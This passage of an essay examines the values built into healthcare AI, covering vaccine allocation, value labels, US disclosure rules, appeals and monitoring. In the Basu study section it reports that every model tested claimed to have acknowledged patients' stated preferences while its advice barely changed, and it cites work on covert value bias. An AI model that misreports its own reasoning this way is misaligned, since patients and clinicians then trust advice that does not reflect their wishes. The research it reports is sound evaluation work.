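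BigDATAwire (2020) quotes a letter in which the chief residents wrote that Stanford's leaders had admitted the error on Tuesday, December 15, but hadn't corrected the formula before vaccinations on Friday, December 18. A dry run therefore does little good unless somebody has the power to delay the launch. After residents protested, Stanford apologised, dropped the formula and gave more doses to frontline residents.

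The reporter Karen Hao told Marketplace that no residents had taken part in deciding how to share out the doses. Hao also found that many other hospitals had ranked staff by department alone. A rule that simple is easier to check, but it would have had the same problem with staff who had no department on record.

### A label that lists values

Michigan Public (2020) reported that residents learned how the formula worked from a chief resident's email, and that Stanford didn't answer NPR's request for an explanation. If Stanford had published the rules beforehand, someone would probably have asked how they treated staff without a location.

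A programme that ranks patients can write such a description straight from its specification. The example programme, with its 800 calls to group B and 200 to group C, might publish this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Avert hospital admissions while staying in touch with people in deprived areas |
| What the system predicts | How much a nurse's call would lower each person's chance of admission |
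| Limit | At least 200 of the 1,000 calls go to group C |
| Trade-off accepted | 56 admissions averted instead of 60 |
| Who gets no call | Everyone in group A, 200 people in group B and 800 in group C |
| How to challenge it | Ask for a call, or write to the committee |

A language model that advises on care has no such list of weights, so someone has to infer its priorities from its answers. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper in NEJM AI, proposes a "Values In the Model" label for clinical AI tools. Kohane led the work, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. The label would show whether a tool tends to recommend aggressive or cautious treatment, whether it puts a patient's wishes ahead of preventing harm, and how much weight it gives to saving resources. Developers would also have to disclose any deliberate slant,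 such as training a model to recommend more procedures for a hospital that is paid per procedure.

Testers would fill in the rest by giving the tool clinical cases that put values in conflict. In one case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses supplements, and her doctors must decide whether to feed her through a tube against her will. Among clinicians, 47% emphasised her autonomy and 53% the duty to prevent imminent harm. Fourteen language models also gave differing answers. The paper calls for a large library of such cases, with answers from patients, clinicians, insurers and others. A label could then show, for instance, that a tool's answers match those of most insurers in 80% of the cases and those of most patients in 55%.

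Labels like this can go out of date quickly. A developer may update the model a few months after the test, and the test cases may end up in the training data of later models, which could then do well on the test without behaving differently in a clinic. The paper acknowledges that testers would have to keep replacing the cases, and it proposes logging what each tool does in real use to check whether the label still fits.

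Buyers may also ignore the label. Most US hospitals with predictive models get them from the company that supplies their records software, and few would replace that software because of a label. It's also unclear who would run the scheme, since, according to the proposal, no existing organisation combines the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics.

### Can anyone fill in the label?

In the growth hormone case, Yu and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4's advice about the same 14-year-old boy changed depending on whether they told it to answer as his doctor, his insurer or his parents. The facts allowed different answers because the boy's hormone level peaked at 8 in a test where the normal range starts above 10 in the United States but above 7 in many other countries. This illustration used one model and one patient, so it can't show how often a role changes the advice. It suggests,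 though, that a label for GPT-4 wouldn't describe an insurer's product that runs on GPT-4, because the insurer's instructions are part of the product.

A label should also show how a tool responds when patients say what they want. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested four models on two cases drawn from Medicaid care notes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu gave each model each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with a preference that changed each time, such as a wish for the safest option. This produced 104 answers, and the models rated how aggressive their own advice was on a scale from 1 to 5.

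| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a stated preference | Changes in the expected direction, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 |

Whenever a patient stated a preference, every model reported having acknowledged it, even if its advice hardly changed. A tool's statement that it considered a patient's wishes is therefore poor evidence that it did. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a more serious possibility, in which a model's own values bias its answer against what the user wants. The paper calls this covert if a user who trusts the model's statements would believe the answer was unbiased. Basu's results can't show whether this happened, because a preference may also have little effect on the advice for ordinary medical reasons.

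Basu, who works for Waymark, the company behind the Washington State study, treats the small changes as a form of misalignment, which seems too strong. Nobody has established how far the advice should move, and someone with chest discomfort may need much the same tests whatever they prefer. The averages include four statements that Basu didn't expect to make advice more or less aggressive, such as a request to hear all the options. In addition, a model that starts at 2 can fall by only one point. The study is best read as a trial of the method because it used two cases, with one run of each, and the models graded themselves.

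In the trial, GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, so a label giving one score for the whole model could mislead a heart clinic. Basu also tried six ways of instructing GPT-5.2 to take more notice of patients. Of the best two, one had it score each option against several criteria and the other had it report its own default leanings. Each raised the number of changes in the expected direction from four to five out of eight, a difference that could easily be chance.

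In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, including Kohane, built a small version of the case library that the label needs. Physicians reviewed 110 draft dilemmas and rejected 60, leaving 50 that each have two defensible courses of action. Twenty-five US physicians each answered every case once, and 12 language models each answered every case ten times.

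To work out priorities from these choices, the researchers scored each action on four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public good). An action scored +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. They then estimated the four weights that best explain the choices, using the same formula as a discrete choice experiment.

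For each value, they subtracted the second action's mark from the first's and multiplied the difference by that value's weight, then added up the results. A higher total meant the first action was more likely to be chosen. Suppose the first action respects a patient's wishes but risks harm, and the second does the opposite. The differences are +2 for autonomy and −2 for nonmaleficence. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on these values has a total of 1.6 − 0.4, or 1.2, and would choose the first action about 77% of the time.

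Finally, the researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group. Eight models fell within the distance from the group's overall profile that included 95% of the individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy shares of 6.1% to 12.8%. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, partly funded the research.

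These percentages look more precise than they are. The conversion stretches differences, so that weights of 0.8 and 0.2 turn into shares nearly ten times apart. The marks are also a matter of judgement. When other physicians re-marked the cases, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the marks on average. With the new marks, the most important value stayed the same for six of the 12 models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for only two. There was much less change in which models were closest to the physicians and which were furthest away. A label could therefore fairly report how closely a tool's choices resemble those of a panel of physicians, but it shouldn't give an exact percentage for each value, such as "autonomy: 6.1%".

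The study also found that a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The physicians were far more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same action. One physician might be just as consistent if asked ten times, but the study didn't test this. The concern is that many patients may get their advice from the same model. If doctors split 55 to 45 on a case, then of 1,000 such patients who see different doctors, about 550 will hear one recommendation and 450 the other, but if all 1,000 consult the same model, nearly all of them will hear the same one.

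The panel contained no patients, so the study provides no data for the part of the label that compares a tool with patients. Most of the physicians came through academic medical centres. The results also apply only to the model versions tested, and developers have since released newer ones.

### What US rules require developers to disclose

The United States already requires a kind of label, but the requirement will soon end. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to show users 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool that comes with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of these attributes, including who built and paid for the tool, whom it is for, what data it learned from, its known risks, how well it performs, and how it will be maintained and monitored. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96%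 of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

In October 2026 ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, issued a rule that ends this requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will no longer have to display the attributes, manage the tool's risks under the certification rules or keep either up to date. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, the audit office of Congress, so the duties apply until then. ONC had first proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and finally removed 14, but it kept its proposal to end this requirement.

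ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and give them more time for what hospitals need. *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients, and ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and for anti-discrimination law.

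A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Nonalgorithmic agrees that few clinicians read the descriptions but argues that they mainly served the committees that buy software and check its safety. The argument is persuasive because a nurse on a night shift can't change which product the hospital bought. But the essay gives no figures for how often committees used the descriptions, so the loss is hard to measure.

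Even the full list of 31 attributes left out much of what a committee needs to know about values. A developer could supply them all without explaining why it chose to predict spending or how many needless calls it accepts for each useful one. Hospitals can still ask for this information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the old attributes at purchase and again with every update. A hospital buying a ranking tool should also require the label, the weights, the threshold and the results of a dry run on its own patients. Large hospital groups will probably find it easier to insist on these terms than small rural hospitals will.

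### Appeals

Some mistakes affect too few people to show up in a count, so patients also need a way to challenge decisions. The UK's liver transplant service has had a National Appeals Panel since January 2011. It considers patients who don't meet the standard criteria for the transplant list but whose doctors think they should be on it.

A patient's transplant centre submits the appeal, and at least four of the other six centres must vote in favour. The panel can approve patients who have a better than even chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life. They must also either face a more than 9% risk of dying from liver disease within a year without a transplant, or have a poor quality of life that a transplant should improve. The panel normally decides non-urgent cases within five working days, and centres must respond to the most urgent cases within 12 hours.

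From 2011 to 2020 the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128, or 86%. It declined 19, and centres withdrew two. Most of the patients it declined had cancer. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant. Of those, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five. The national figures for adults having a planned first transplant are about 95% and 83%. The two groups of patients differ too much for a close comparison, but making exceptions doesn't appear to have wasted livers.

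The 86% approval rate could mean that the panel agrees to nearly everything, that the standard criteria are too strict, or that doctors appeal only when they expect to win. There were about 15 appeals a year, and the figures don't include patients whose doctors decided not to appeal. Approval also gives patients only an ordinary place on the list, and ten of the 23 approved adults who never had a transplant came off it because they had become too ill. Challenging a patient's rank would need a different process, which the liver scheme's review has recommended.

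The panel depends on a doctor who knows that the patient has missed out. Someone in group C who never got a call may have neither such a doctor nor a refusal letter. The programme could begin by telling everyone on its list, once a year and in plain language, that it ranks patients, what it ranks them by and how to ask for a call.

It could then respond to each complaint according to its cause. If the record is wrong, for example because it lacks a new medicine, staff can correct it and rerun the ranking. If the record is right but the formula doesn't suit the person, a nurse can call them anyway. If someone objects to the policy itself, a call won't resolve the complaint, and it should go to the committee that set the goal.

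The programme could reserve 50 of its 1,000 calls for appeals, so that a successful appeal doesn't take a call away from somebody else. Taking these calls from group B would mean averting three fewer admissions there, though calls to people who appeal may avert some. Any calls unused by autumn can go back to group B.

Most appeals will come from people with the time and confidence to write in, so the programme should also check some cases that nobody has raised. Suppose clinicians read the records of 50 people, drawn at random from the 2,000 who got no call, and think that five of them should have had one. That suggests about 200 such people among the 2,000, though with so small a sample the true number could be from about 70 to 440. Any feature the five share matters more than the total, because it can show what to correct. If they all lack a blood pressure reading, correcting the formula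 will help everyone in that position, including people who would never have appealed.

### Revising the specification

A named person should own the specification and have the authority to suspend it. At Stanford, leaders had three days between admitting the error and giving the first doses. An owner could have switched that week to a simple fallback prepared in advance, such as a lottery among staff who treat patients.

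The owner also needs a date by which the committee must renew the specification or let it lapse. Without one, a system that seems to work will stay in use by default. The owner needs a deadline for putting agreed changes into effect too, because they can wait for years, as they did in the UK liver scheme. Yu and colleagues point out that society's values can change, as can its diseases and treatments, so the programme should ask patients and the public for their priorities again every few years, even if the predictions remain accurate.

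Between reviews, the owner compares results with what the programme expected, separately for each group. It helps to decide beforehand which results will lead to an early review, because people who like the system can explain away almost any figure after they have seen it. For the example programme, the triggers might be:

| Measure | Expected over a year | Trigger for an early review |
|---|---|---|
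| Admissions among the 800 people called in group B | 72 | 90 or more |
| Admissions among the 200 people called in group C | 16 | 20 or more |
| Wrongly omitted people in a random sample of 50 | 5 or fewer | 10 or more |
| New version of the supplier's model | None | Any |
| New payment contract | None | Any |

The trigger for group B works well. If the calls are as effective as expected, the chance of 90 or more admissions in a year is only about 2%. If the calls have no effect, about 120 people will go into hospital, and the trigger is almost certain to detect the problem.

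Group C is harder to monitor because the programme calls fewer of its members. If the calls work, there is an 18% chance of a false alarm. If they do nothing, the expected number of admissions is 24, and there is a 16% chance that the total will stay below the trigger of 20 and the failure will be missed. Raising the trigger to 24 would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 3% but would miss a failure nearly half the time. The committee therefore has to choose another exchange rate, this time between needless reviews and missed failures. It could also combine two years of results, which would reduce both kinds of error, but if the calls were useless, people would keep getting them for longer.

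A bad winter could raise admissions in every group and set off both triggers. In the example, everyone in group C has the same expected benefit, so the programme can choose the 200 people at random without reducing the total expected benefit. It can then compare them with the other 800. If 10% of the people called are admitted to hospital and 15% of the others are, the calls are probably still working.

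The owner should also record how often staff overrule the system. Nonalgorithmic describes a pilot in which Medicare uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, which brought the total to 84%. The public knows this only because officials kept records and a campaign group sued to obtain them. For an outreach list, the owner would count the names that nurses add or skip and record their reasons.

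When a trigger leads to a change, the programme should run both the old and new specifications on last year's patients and publish how many people in each group would gain or lose a call. Under accountability for reasonableness, it would also publish its reasons and give people a chance to object before the change takes effect. An urgent fault can justify acting first, as long as the temporary version has an early expiry date. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell what caused any difference, and keeping the old version lets the owner restore it if the new one does worse.
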